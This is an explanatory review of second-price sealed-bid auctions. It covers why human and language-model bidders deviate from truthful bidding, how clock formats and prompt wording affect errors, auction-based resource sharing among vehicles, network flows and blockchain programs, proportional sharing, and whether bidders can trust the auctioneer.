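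The rate of truthful bidding varies a lot between experiments. In *Auctions*, a survey of this research, Kagel and Levin (2008) give 77 percent as the highest rate they know of. That figure comes from the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, where the rate reached 85.5 percent in the last ten rounds. In Cooper and Fang's auctions between two bidders, just under 40 percent of bids were truthful, and most of the others were overbids.

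### Why experience helps so little

Only 2 of the 21 students in the 1993 second-price auctions bid exactly their value throughout at least the last five rounds. The others didn't learn to do so from losing money, which also happened rarely. In groups of five, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so each student lost money in only about 5 percent of auctions on average. Bidding high seemed harmless because most wins were profitable.

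Georganas and colleagues also found little learning. Their participants bid too low at first but quickly raised their bids. After the first three rounds, there was no significant trend in any treatment.

Years of practice outside the laboratory don't seem to help much either. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum, and the site raises the bid only as far as needed to stay ahead, so the winner pays roughly the second-highest maximum. In *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011) invited regular eBay users to bid in sealed second-price auctions with assigned values. According to Kagel and Levin's 2008 survey, which used an earlier version of this work, 21 percent of the eBay users' bids were within five cents of the bidder's assigned value, compared with 27 percent of the students' bids. But the eBay users underbid slightly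 more often than they overbid, 41 percent of the time against 38 percent.

Experience changed the direction of bidders' errors more than their frequency. Users who had sold on eBay underbid in 51 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for those who had only bought. In their survey, Kagel and Levin suggest that sellers carried over a habit from their usual business, where they have to buy an item below its value to profit from reselling it.

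### How much welfare do these errors cost?

Overbidding reduces welfare only when the overbids differ enough that the bidder with the highest value loses. Say A, B and C have values of 10, 7 and 4. If each bids 1 above their value, A still wins but pays 8 instead of 7, and welfare is unchanged. If B bids 4 above their value and A bids truthfully, B wins and welfare falls from 10 to 7.

A later reanalysis of the 1993 bids found that overbidding stayed equally frequent, but the auctions became more efficient over time because the size of the overbids varied less. The students seem to have learned to bid more like each other, but not to bid truthfully.

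Researchers usually measure efficiency as the winner's value divided by the highest value. Kagel and Levin survey two experiments in which one of the two bidders tended to have the higher value. Second-price auctions in these experiments were 97 to 99 percent efficient, and first-price auctions were 95 to 98 percent efficient. In one of the experiments, only 46 percent of second-price bids were truthful, so most of the errors must have been too small to change the winner.

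In an experiment by Shogren, Parkhurst and McIntosh with ten bidders, the bidder with the highest value won only 42.5 percent of the time. That figure overstates the inefficiency, because the two highest of ten values spread evenly between 0 and 20 differ by only 1.8 on average, and one of the two bidders with those values won 70 percent of the auctions. The eBay users' auctions were less efficient than those of earlier laboratory participants, although Garratt and colleagues found that revenue was not significantly different from what truthful bidding would have raised.

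### Why a rising clock makes the right choice easier

Standard game theory does not explain why people do better with a clock, since truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in both formats. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter test than dominance. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where a player could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has an obviously dominant strategy.

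The clock auction passes this test. Suppose the item is worth 10 to A and the price has reached 6. Quitting now earns A zero, while staying until the price reaches 10 and then quitting earns zero or more. Once the price has passed 10, staying can earn at most zero, which quitting guarantees. In both cases A can see the right choice without thinking about what the other bidders might do.

Truthful bidding is not obviously dominant in the sealed-bid auction, because the best result of overbidding is better than the worst result of truthful bidding. If A values the item at 10, a bid of 11 might win it for 1 and earn 9, while a truthful bid of 10 might lose and earn nothing. These two results can't arise from the same rival bids, since a bid of 10 would also have won at a price of 1, but A has to compare the two bids case by case to notice this. Li proves that a person who knows what each strategy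 might lead to, but cannot make such comparisons, will recognise a dominant strategy only if it is obviously dominant. Li also proves that every obviously strategy-proof way to sell an item is essentially a generalised clock auction.

Li tested the idea with three pairs of mechanisms. The two mechanisms in each pair led to the same outcome if people played their dominant strategies, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, participants chose the dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, even after playing each mechanism five times with feedback.

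Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that about half of the sealed bids in Li's experiment were truthful and about 40 percent were overbids. Using published statistics from that experiment and a later one, they estimate that people's bids differed from their values by 9.3 percent of the average value in sealed-bid auctions, 5.8 percent in clock auctions that don't show when rivals leave, and 3.5 percent in clock auctions that do.

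The difference between the two clocks is a problem for Li's theory, because truthful bidding is obviously dominant in both. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) cite an experiment that separated the clock's features. Some participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock reveal the outcome. This display alone accounted for about half of the clock auction's advantage, and information about rivals leaving accounted for most of the rest. Letting participants decide as the price rose, which makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, had no significant effect of its own after the first few rounds. So Li's theory may explain how people bid at first, but much of the later advantage seems to come from what the auction shows them.

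### Why do people overbid?

People overbid partly because the penalty for it is small. When Georganas and colleagues raised the penalty for losses, overbidding fell immediately, and when they lowered it, overbidding rose immediately, so participants were reacting to the new stakes rather than to recent losses. Of 31 participants who lost money at the ordinary rate, 29 lost money again when the researchers cut losses to a tenth of that rate.

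Shogren and colleagues also found smaller errors when mistakes could cost more. They gave some participants prizes based on their total earnings over 20 auctions, with $120 for first place and $5 for the last three. The average overbid was 0.96, compared with 6.28 in ordinary auctions, but bids in the ordinary auctions varied widely, and a few huge ones probably raised that average.

However, large penalties don't make the dominant strategy obvious. In the sessions that Georganas and colleagues began with twentyfold losses, 10 of the 51 participants went bankrupt, 9 of them in the first 10 rounds. Small penalties also don't explain why most errors are overbids.

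Misjudged odds would explain why people bid too high rather than too low. Kagel, Harstad and Levin suspected that people notice that a higher bid wins more often but fail to see that all the extra wins come at a loss. Georganas and colleagues built a model in which a bidder thinks rivals' values are closer to the top of the range than they are, and so overestimates how much a higher bid improves the chance of winning. The bidder also underestimates the price to be paid in those extra wins. If both mistakes are slight, the model predicts overbidding of about 5 percent with losses at the ordinary rate, 10 percent when losses are cut to a tenth and 0.5 percent when they are multiplied by 20. This fits the observed pattern. It is also consistent with people bidding more truthfully in clock auctions, where bidders who stay in too long can see that the price has passed their value.

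Some evidence also suggests that people overbid out of spite, to make a rival pay more. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, truthful bidding became much less common when participants knew their rivals' values, and overbidding largely replaced it. But when Cooper and Fang gave participants imprecise information about the rival's value, truthful bidding became more common, especially when the information was more precise.

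Spite is a poor explanation for overbidding when rivals' values are unknown. Kagel and Levin point out in their survey that a spiteful bidder should also overbid in a clock auction, but people rarely do. Spite should also affect bidders with low values most, but in the 1993 experiment the size of the overbid did not depend on the bidder's value. Georganas and colleagues found that only 12 of 867 bids between 95 and 100 came from participants with values in the bottom quarter of the range.

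A model in which people enjoy winning fits the bids of Georganas and colleagues' participants slightly better than their own model does, but it also doesn't explain why people would enjoy winning a sealed-bid auction more than a clock auction. The explanation that fits the evidence best is that people misjudge the odds and the penalties are too small to correct their mistakes.

### How older language models bid

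Zhu and colleagues ran similar auctions with language models. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were whole numbers from 0 to 49, and each bidder wrote a short plan before acting. In the clock auction, the price rose in steps of $0.50 and bidders did not learn when others left. The researchers chose four older models because they understood the task but still made errors. The table shows the average difference, in dollars, between bid and value.

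| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid below their values on average in the sealed format and came closer to them in the clock format. Gemma's average underbid was more than a fifth of the average value, and some of the models' bids were $10 to $20 away from the value. Claude's overbids and underbids partly cancelled out, so its average makes its bidding look more accurate than it was. In a larger set of Claude's sealed bids, the average error was about $2, counting overbids and underbids alike.

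The models seem to have underbid because their most common plan was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit, which makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o made such a plan in 66 percent of first-price auctions, 68 percent of second-price auctions and 60 percent of third-price auctions, and it bid between 82 and 88 percent of its value under all three rules. The students in the 1993 experiment, by contrast, switched from underbidding to overbidding when the pricing rule changed. GPT-4o's errors therefore seem to come more from using a strategy suited to another kind of auction than from misjudging the odds.

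Shah and colleagues, in a study revised in September 2026, compared five models with people. In second-price auctions with independent values, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B, a small open model, mostly underbid when they erred. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, as about two thirds of its errors were overbids. When bidders' values tended to rise and fall together, Claude mostly underbid too. In Kagel and Levin's groups of five people, about 92 percent of untruthful bids were overbids.

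In second-price auctions with independent values, people's bids were off by an estimated 5.6 percent of the average value, compared with 3.0 percent for Gemini, 8.7 percent for GPT-4o, 9.7 percent for Claude and 55 percent for Llama. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when they let models see the results of earlier auctions.

Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and smaller errors with a clock, although the clock results for Claude and Gemini rest on only 46 bids each. Shah and colleagues conclude that such models could help a designer guess which of two formats people will find harder, but not how far or in which direction people will err.

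### Which explanations help a model

Zhu and colleagues also changed the text accompanying the sealed-bid auction without changing the rules. The table shows some of these changes and the average distance between bid and value across the four older models. The starting figures differ slightly because the researchers compared the changes with different sets of ordinary auctions.

| Change to the text | Average error before | Average error after |
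|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bidder wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether one wins, not the price | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| States that all bidders are rational and know this about each other | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Calls the highest rival bid the "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the others are likely to bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
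| Tells the bidder to dislike risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The two most helpful texts explained that a bid doesn't set the price the bidder pays. Asking about rivals or telling the model to dislike risk introduced considerations that a bidder can ignore in this auction, and its bids got worse. The small changes from the worst-case question and the "price to win" wording may be due to chance. Even the larger effects are uncertain, because they are not statistically significant in a stricter test that accounts for having only four models.

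A model's plan did not reliably show whether a text had improved its bids. After the explanation that the bid does not set the price, the models' bids improved, but none of their 600 plans repeated this point. After the worst-case question, the share of plans that discussed the worst case rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids barely changed.

Shah and colleagues tried describing the sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would automatically leave a rising clock. People's sealed bids improved once they had watched a clock reveal the outcome, but a description alone did not help them. Among the models, GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent of the average value, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. Claude's fell only slightly, from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, and the share of its bids within 2 percent of the value dropped from 28 to 7 percent. Without the description, Claude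 bid sometimes above the value and sometimes below it; with the description, it consistently bid slightly below.

### More capable models

GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its value in Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions, with an average error of 0.2 percent of the average value. In the clock auctions, its output included the dominant strategy, but it never completed the step-by-step procedure and so produced no usable bids. It did much worse when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and bidders had to allow for the winner's curse, deviating from the theoretical benchmark by about 15 percent on average.

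In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report on four stronger models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Their average error under the ordinary description was only $0.03, so there was almost no error for the helpful texts to reduce. The share of plans containing a formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant ranged from 12 percent for Gemini to 55 percent for GPT-5.

However, the "price to win" wording raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. The text still made clear that the winner would pay the highest rival bid, but Claude derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction in many of its plans. With three bidders, that means bidding two thirds of one's value, which is about $8 too low for an average value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were unaffected.

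## How do autonomous agents share resources with it?

Computer programs can use a second-price sealed-bid auction to share processor time, wireless channels or network links. Each program acts for a user, works out what the resource is currently worth to that user, and bids, sometimes thousands of times a second.

### Why designers choose the rule

Tan and colleagues consider it impractical for a central planner to collect everyone's needs and compute the best allocation when vehicles send computing tasks to nearby servers. Information about the servers' load reaches the planner late, the best allocation takes too long to compute, and vehicles are reluctant to share information about their aims. In an auction, each vehicle sums up its needs and aims in one number, its bid. The auctioneer can compare a bid of 10 with a bid of 7 without knowing that the first vehicle is in a hurry and the second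 wants to save energy.

Bids are also short messages. In DMart, the data-centre network design in *Bring Your Own Objective*, a bid travels in a 12-byte header. Sealed bids need less communication than open ones. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992), in *Spawn*, compared sealed-bid and English auctions in a system for sharing idle workstations. The results were about the same, but the English auctions used much more computing time because of the extra messages.

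In a single auction, a program that bids truthfully would also not need to model its rivals. That benefit is less certain here, because programs that share a resource usually compete for it repeatedly.

### Early computing markets

Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, proposed scheduling processor time by auction, with a waiting task's bid rising steadily. The Spawn system applied a similar idea to a network of workstations. Owners of idle machines sold slices of processor time, often 60 seconds long, to the highest bidder, who paid the second-highest bid. If only one task bid, it paid nothing.

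Each application received a steady income of artificial money and divided it among its subtasks. In the main experiments, each subtask bid everything it had. In a simulation with 64 machines, three applications with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 received processor time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1.

The proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy assumes that a bidder would rather keep its money than pay more than an item is worth. A Spawn task had no other use for its money, so its bids were not truthful in this sense. The auction therefore divided time according to income, and deciding who deserved a larger income was mostly up to the system's administrators.

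Prices for a single machine could be volatile. Waldspurger and colleagues simulated three tasks that earned $1, $2 and $3 per auction and saved their money until they won. The price averaged $6, the tasks' combined income, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues then suggested dropping the auction and giving each task a share of the processor proportional to its income.

### Vehicles that bid for computing slots

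Tan and colleagues designed DRACO for vehicles that cannot process all their tasks on board. These tasks include recognising objects in camera images and planning a path. A vehicle sends a request to a roadside unit, which auctions slots on nearby servers. The request contains a bid, a deadline and an estimate of the computing resources needed. If there are k slots for a type of task, the k highest bidders each get one and pay the highest losing bid.

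A vehicle can also wait before bidding. It may face less competition later, but waiting uses up time before the deadline, and the vehicle may then have to bid more. If the roadside unit rejects a request, the vehicle can try again a limited number of times.

After each round, the vehicle learns the result, the price and how busy the servers are. Its earnings in the model include a bonus that shrinks as the servers get busier, which gives it a reason to avoid adding to the load when they are already busy.

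Each vehicle uses a form of fictitious self-play to learn how much to bid and how long to wait. One neural network learns the best response to the other vehicles, using recent prices in place of their bids, along with the vehicle's own requests, the servers' load and the vehicle's past earnings. A second network predicts what the vehicle would usually do, based on its past actions. The vehicle mixes the two answers, giving the best response a weight of 1/t in round t. Its behavior therefore changes more and more slowly, which makes it easier for the others to adapt.

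### What to bid when losing has a cost

In DRACO, a vehicle that bids and loses incurs a cost c, which stands for the delay and the communication needed to bid again. If the slot is worth v and the price is p, the vehicle earns v − p by winning and −c by losing. Winning is better if v − p > −c, which means that

p < v + c.

The vehicle's own bid doesn't affect p, so the usual proof applies with v + c in place of v, and the dominant strategy is to bid v + c. The bidder in the earlier example, with a value of 10 and a penalty of 2 for losing, should therefore bid 12. If the price is 11, it wins at a net loss of 1, which is smaller than the penalty of 2.

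These bids also maximize welfare, if it includes the costs of losing. Suppose vehicle A has a value of 10 and a losing cost of 1, while B has a value of 9 and a losing cost of 3. A bids 11 and B bids 12, so B wins. Welfare is 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 10 − 3 = 7 if A had won. In general, welfare with one slot is the winner's v + c minus the sum of all the vehicles' losing costs. That sum is the same whoever wins, so welfare is highest when the slot goes to the vehicle with the highest v + c.

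If every vehicle has the same losing cost c, the order of the bids does not change, and the price rises by c. With values of 10, 7 and 4 and a losing cost of 2, the bids are 12, 9 and 6. The first vehicle still wins, but it pays 9 instead of 7.

The decision to wait has no such simple answer. Suppose a vehicle has a value of 10 and a losing cost of 2, and would pay about 7 if it won. Waiting would cost it 1, after allowing for its later chances. If its probability of winning now is w, bidding is better than waiting when

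3w − 2(1 − w) > −1,

or when w is above 20 percent. That probability depends on the other vehicles, so the vehicle has to estimate it.

The chance to bid again also changes the best bid. If a second attempt would be worth 1.5 on average, losing the first one leaves the vehicle only 0.5 worse off, and it should bid 10.5 instead of 12. The value of a second attempt depends on future competition, so a vehicle in DRACO has to learn that value, even though its best bid in an isolated round is easy to calculate.

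### What the equilibrium theorem covers

For rounds with more requests than slots, Tan and colleagues state a theorem that a vehicle's best response is a linear function of its value, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and welfare is at its maximum. But they also write that the vehicles' budgets and costs make the auction no longer incentive-compatible, meaning that truthful bidding is no longer best.

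The two statements are compatible as far as costs are concerned. Bidding v + c is linear, dominant and efficient, though it is not truthful if v is the vehicle's value. The argument above works for any number of vehicles.

Budgets are more of a problem, because the highest bid may no longer come from the vehicle with the highest v + c. A vehicle that has to limit its average spending should pace its bids, which here means bidding (v + c)/(1 + λ). This is still linear in v, but λ can differ between vehicles. Suppose v + c is 10 for A and 6 for B, and only A is short of money, so λ is 1 for A and 0 for B. A then bids 5 and loses to B, which bids 6.

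Tan and colleagues' proof extends one in *Wireless Channel Allocation Using An Auction Algorithm*, by Sun, Zheng and Modiano. In that paper, two users compete for each time slot on a wireless channel, and the quality of each user's connection varies at random. Each user has a limit on its average spending, and leftover money is worthless. In equilibrium, each bids a fixed multiple of its current connection quality.

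If connection quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and both users have the same budget, the user with the better connection always wins, so the channel carries as much data as possible. If one user has twice the other's budget, it bids a multiple of its connection quality that is a third higher, so it wins unless the other's connection is more than a third better. By Sun and colleagues' formulas, total throughput is then about 98 percent of the maximum, and it falls towards 75 percent as the budgets become more unequal. They prove that the allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning neither user could get more without the other getting less, but this is a weaker property than maximum welfare.

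In DRACO, a vehicle cannot bid more than its budget. Tan and colleagues assume that no vehicle's value v exceeds its budget, but its best bid, v plus the losing cost c, still may. For example, a vehicle with a value of 10, a losing cost of 2 and a budget of 10 can bid only 10 instead of 12, so it may lose to a vehicle with a lower v + c.

The appendix gives the form of the best response when two vehicles compete for one type of slot, and describes the extension to other cases as straightforward. The detailed proof of the equilibrium and welfare results is in an online supplement. The best response is linear only for values at which the vehicle might either win or lose. A vehicle sure to lose can bid anything below its rival's lowest bid, and one sure to win can bid anything above its rival's highest.

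This freedom allows the kind of bad equilibrium described earlier. Suppose both vehicles have values between 0 and 1 and a losing cost of 0.5. The first always bids its value plus 2, and the second always bids a tenth of its value. The second could win only by paying at least 2, which is more than winning is ever worth to it. The first always wins and pays at most 0.1. Neither gains by changing its strategy, but the slot often goes to the vehicle that values it less. The welfare result can therefore hold for the equilibrium in which vehicles bid v + c, but not for every equilibrium.

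Tan and colleagues also prove that the outcome allocates resources optimally if values rise linearly with the resources a request needs. Here, an allocation is optimal if the winning requests use as many resources as possible, given a fixed ratio between what the two vehicles receive on average when they win.

A separate theorem covers rounds with enough slots for everybody. The price is then zero and all requests succeed, so vehicles only decide whether to send a request now or wait. Tan and colleagues prove that these decisions lead to an equilibrium, but it need not be the best one for the group. Suppose a request makes the servers slightly busier, which lowers the payoff of each of 30 vehicles by 0.01, while waiting would lower the sender's payoff by 0.1. The sender gains 0.09 by sending the request now, but the other 29 vehicles lose a total of 0.29.

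All these results apply only to a static situation in which vehicles already play their equilibrium strategies. Tan and colleagues do not prove that learning vehicles will reach such an equilibrium when slots are scarce, and they note that fictitious self-play converges only in certain classes of games. In a related journal paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Network Resource Allocation through Auction* (2022), Tan, Khalili and colleagues also claim a provable equilibrium only for the static case.

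### What the simulations measured

Tan and colleagues simulated 30 vehicles that sent tasks to one nearby server and one remote server. Each task needed 3 or 30 units of computing resources and had a deadline of 50 or 300 milliseconds. A request failed if the roadside unit rejected it or a server didn't complete it in time.

On average, about 40 percent fewer requests failed when the vehicles learned. In one training run, the failure rate was 14 percent with learning and 20 percent without. When vehicles could retry up to five times, those that learned retried 32 percent less on average. They also used the remote server better. Information about its load arrived late, so without learning the server alternated between too much work and too little.

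The vehicles that did not learn never changed their priority, so the roadside unit handled their requests in order of arrival. Both groups used the same method to spread work across the servers. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of learning when to wait and learning what to bid. Every run used the same payment rule, so the results cannot show whether a second-price auction works better than a first-price one.

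Several results suggest that waiting produced much of the improvement. Learning helped less when vehicles could make more attempts, which Tan and colleagues attribute to trial and error being able to replace well-timed waiting. Learning also helped when capacity was plentiful and prices mattered less. Vehicles that bid low learned to wait longer than those that bid high, and failures fell most for vehicles with small budgets.

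In a second set of simulations, vehicles passed through a road junction with traffic lights. Tan and colleagues trained the vehicles with plenty of computing capacity, then tested them with less capacity and faster, more variable traffic. Without further training, these vehicles still had fewer failures than vehicles that did not learn.

### A different price in the follow-up

*Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Khalili and Karl, 2024) extends the system to vehicles whose priorities change over time. A vehicle may at first mostly prioritize avoiding failed requests and later give more weight to fairness to others. Each vehicle starts from a shared trained model and adapts it to its own priorities. On a small single-board computer, the model took 6 milliseconds to choose an action.

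This version changes the price when there are several slots. In DRACO, the winners of n slots pay the (n + 1)th-highest bid. Here they pay the nth-highest, which is the lowest winning bid, so bidders again have a reason to bid below their value. With one slot, the winner still pays the second-highest bid. The change may be a mistake in the description, because Tan, Khalili and Karl still call the auction second-price and do not explain the new rule.

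They also set the cost of losing equal to the value of the slot multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the vehicle's priorities. If the winner paid the highest losing bid, the best bid for a vehicle with value v and weight W would be (1 + W)v. A vehicle with a value of 7 and a weight of 1 would bid 14 and beat one with a value of 10 and a weight of 0. This outcome maximises welfare if the costs of losing are real, but if they are only a device for training the vehicles, the slot should go to the vehicle that values it at 10.

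### Auctions on every network link

DMart, presented in February 2026, re-auctions each link in a data-centre network after every round trip of a signal, which took about 10 microseconds in simulations. The bidders are flows, each a stream of data from one server to another. A flow submits the same bid on every link along its path and can send data only if it wins them all.

A flow can often wait, so it should bid the difference between what it expects to gain by winning now and what it expects to gain by losing now. Suppose a flow needs to send for one more round, and meeting its deadline is worth 10. The price in each round is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In the last round before the deadline, the flow should bid 10, and its expected gain is 5. One round earlier, losing would still leave it with an expected gain of 5, so it should bid only 5. With three rounds left, it should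 bid 3.75. Its bid rises as the deadline approaches, so flows that can wait give way to more urgent ones.

The designers' proof that such bids are dominant depends on price-taking, the condition that a bid does not affect later prices. This is plausible for a short flow among thousands, but not for a large one that could overbid early to delay its rivals until they miss their deadlines and give up. DMart therefore hides the prices of individual links from the bidding programs and shows them only the overall distribution of prices. It also charges each flow once, at the end. These measures make it harder for a program to discover that its bids affect later prices, but they do not remove the effect. The designers assume that bidders cooperate and do not claim to protect fully against coalitions.

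Another problem arises when several links on a path are congested, because the analysis treats the path as one auction at its most congested link, but a flow pays the sum of the prices on all its links. Suppose sending now is worth 30 to a flow that has to cross two links, and the highest rival bid on each is 20. If the flow bids 30 on each, it wins both and pays 40, which is 10 more than sending is worth to it.

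In simulations with 144 servers, DMart missed about half as many deadlines at high load as pFabric, a scheduler that favors flows with the least data left to send. Short flows finished about as quickly under both. Prices remained stable as the traffic changed, although the designers have no general proof that they always will. The simulations compared DMart with other schedulers, not with other payment rules, so as with DRACO, the results do not isolate the effect of charging the second-highest bid.

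The language-model agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* face a similar difficulty, because an unfinished task's value to a buyer depends on how others will bid for it in the next auction.

### Trading programs on blockchains

Some blockchain systems run these auctions with real money. Adadurov and colleagues give the example of Timeboost, which uses a second-price sealed-bid auction to sell access to an "express lane" on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Transactions in the express lane are processed sooner. The Polygon blockchain instead uses a first-price auction to sell the right to profit from particular trading opportunities.

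In March 2026 Adadurov and colleagues published an analysis of 2.2 million Ethereum transactions from September 2024 to August 2025. They applied a model of correlated values to past payments and estimated that sellers would have earned $10 million to $18 million more with a second-price or English auction than with a first-price one. The increase ranges from 3.3 to 32 percent, depending on the assumed correlation and number of bidders. The most valuable 1 percent of transactions produced 68 percent of all revenue, so the result depends heavily on how programs would bid on those few transactions.

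This goal differs from DRACO's. The bidders in the model are alike, so the bidder with the highest value wins in either format, and the extra revenue is only a transfer from the trading programs to the sellers.

In first-price auctions, programs can gain by predicting their rivals' bids, which doesn't help in a single second-price auction with private values. Adadurov and colleagues cite a study of Polygon by Seoev and colleagues, who trained programs on past auctions. These programs captured 49 percent of the available profits when they competed with all existing traders, and 81 percent when they replaced the market leader. They did much better than fixed strategies based on equilibrium theory.

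### Sharing in proportion to bids

Processor time and bandwidth can be divided among several winners. One could split them into small units and sell these one after another by second-price auction, but Bae, Beigman and colleagues point out in *Sequential Bandwidth and Power Auctions for Spectrum Sharing* that bidders then no longer have the dominant strategy that leads to an efficient outcome when a single item is sold.

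The VCG mechanism can handle divisible resources and keeps truthful bidding dominant. However, each agent would have to report what every possible share is worth to it (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*). The progressive second-price auction is a compromise that uses short bids. *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction for Network Bandwidth Sharing* (Lazar and Semret, 1999) shows that it has an efficient approximate equilibrium, in which every user bids what a little more bandwidth is worth to them and no user can gain more than a small amount by bidding differently.

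Proportional sharing, also called the Kelly mechanism, is even simpler. Each agent pays what it bids and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested a rule of the same form for Spawn, with income in place of bids.

Suppose the whole resource is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C, and the value of a share is proportional to its size. In equilibrium, A pays 2.42 and receives 59 percent, B pays 1.70 and receives 41 percent, and C stays out. Welfare is about 8.8. A second-price auction for the whole resource would give it all to A, and welfare would be 10.

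The comparison changes if each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose only A and B take part and each one's value grows with the square root of its share, so half the resource is worth 71 percent as much as the whole. Giving everything to A still produces 10, while the best possible division produces 12.2. Proportional sharing produces 12.1 in equilibrium. Whenever values grow at a constant or slowing rate as the share increases, proportional sharing achieves at least 75 percent of the maximum welfare in equilibrium.

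Caragiannis and colleagues improve this guarantee by making shares proportional to bids raised to the power of 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1, and charging everyone the same price per unit. Welfare in equilibrium is then at least

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

of the maximum. This is 75 percent when α is 1, which is ordinary proportional sharing, 89 percent when α is 1/4, and 99 percent when α is 1/100. Surprisingly, the guarantee breaks down if α actually reaches zero. The rule then becomes a first-price auction in which tied winners share equally, and with n bidders an equilibrium may achieve only 2/n of the maximum.

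Proportional sharing has no dominant strategy, because an agent's best bid depends on how much the others pay in total. But it gives learning programs more feedback, because any change in a bid changes the bidder's own share and payment. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulated second-price auctions, the losing program stopped learning because none of its possible bids changed its result.

*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) proves that bids converge to the only equilibrium when each agent's value grows with the logarithm of its share and all agents use the same learning method. The proof covers three methods, and for two of them it requires that the agents' values differ only by a constant factor. In simulations where agents used different methods, bids sometimes failed to converge, but the agents' average earnings stayed close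 to their equilibrium levels.

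## Can bidders trust the auctioneer and each other?

The winner of a second-price sealed-bid auction has to trust the auctioneer, because the price depends on a bid that the winner never sees. Suppose the true bids are 10 and 7. The auctioneer can invent a bid of 9.99 and charge the winner that amount instead of 7. The winner knows only its own bid and the price, so it cannot tell the invented bid from a real one.

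An auctioneer can also have a friend submit a fake bid. If the friend bids before anyone opens the envelopes, the fake bid works like a hidden reserve price and may leave the item unsold. An auctioneer who reads the real bids first avoids that risk. In a first-price auction, the winner can check the payment against its own bid. Vickrey called that format "automatically self-policing" (quoted in Akbarpour and Li, 2020, *Credible Auctions*).

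Publishing the price gives little protection. If B bid 7 and knows that it was A's only rival, a published price of 9.99 exposes the fraud. But if C also took part, B and C will each assume that the other bid 9.99.

In Lucking-Reiley's study of stamp sales, cited by Akbarpour and Li, a Connecticut auctioneer confessed to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mailed-in bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

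### What suspicion does to the bids

Suppose n bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and each expects the auctioneer to charge the winner its full bid with probability q and the honest price otherwise. The same calculation as for the first-price auction gives an equilibrium bid of

(n − 1)v/(n − 1 + q).

If q is 0, everyone bids truthfully, and if q is 1, everyone bids as in a first-price auction. With three bidders and q equal to one half, each bids 80 percent of its value. When q is above 0, no bid is dominant, because the best bid depends on the rivals' bids and on how honest the auctioneer is.

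By the revenue equivalence theorem, average revenue is the same for every q, as long as bidders are right about q. An auctioneer therefore gains only by cheating more often than bidders expect. An honest auctioneer whom bidders suspect of cheating earns less than one they trust. In the example with three bidders, the average price falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that suspicion may also keep bidders away. In its laboratory experiment, a participant played the seller and kept the revenue. In one treatment, the seller could overcharge the winner. In theory, this should have turned the auction into a first-price auction, but it did not, apparently because many sellers disliked breaking the rules.

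### Which auctions keep the auctioneer honest?

Akbarpour and Li study an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder observes has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of rival values would have led to the same observations under the rules. An auction is credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from any safe deviation.

No auction can have all three of the properties in the table if only the winner pays and the seller earns the highest possible average revenue. This result assumes that bidders have independent private values from the same distribution, which must satisfy a standard technical condition.

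| Auction, with the best reserve price | One sealed bid each | Dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Each format is also the only one with its pair of properties, although the result for the ascending auction needs some further technical conditions.

The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 10, and the seller has no use for the item, so the best reserve price is 5. B leaves at 7, and only A remains. The auctioneer could pretend that B was still bidding until the price reached 8, but with probability one third A would leave before then and the item would go unsold. Average revenue would be 5.33 instead of 7. In the sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer has already read A's bid and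 can raise the price without risk.

Auction houses sometimes invent bids. Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out these "chandelier bids" to suggest more demand than there is. In Akbarpour and Li's model, such bids are not profitable for the auctioneer once the price is above the reserve.

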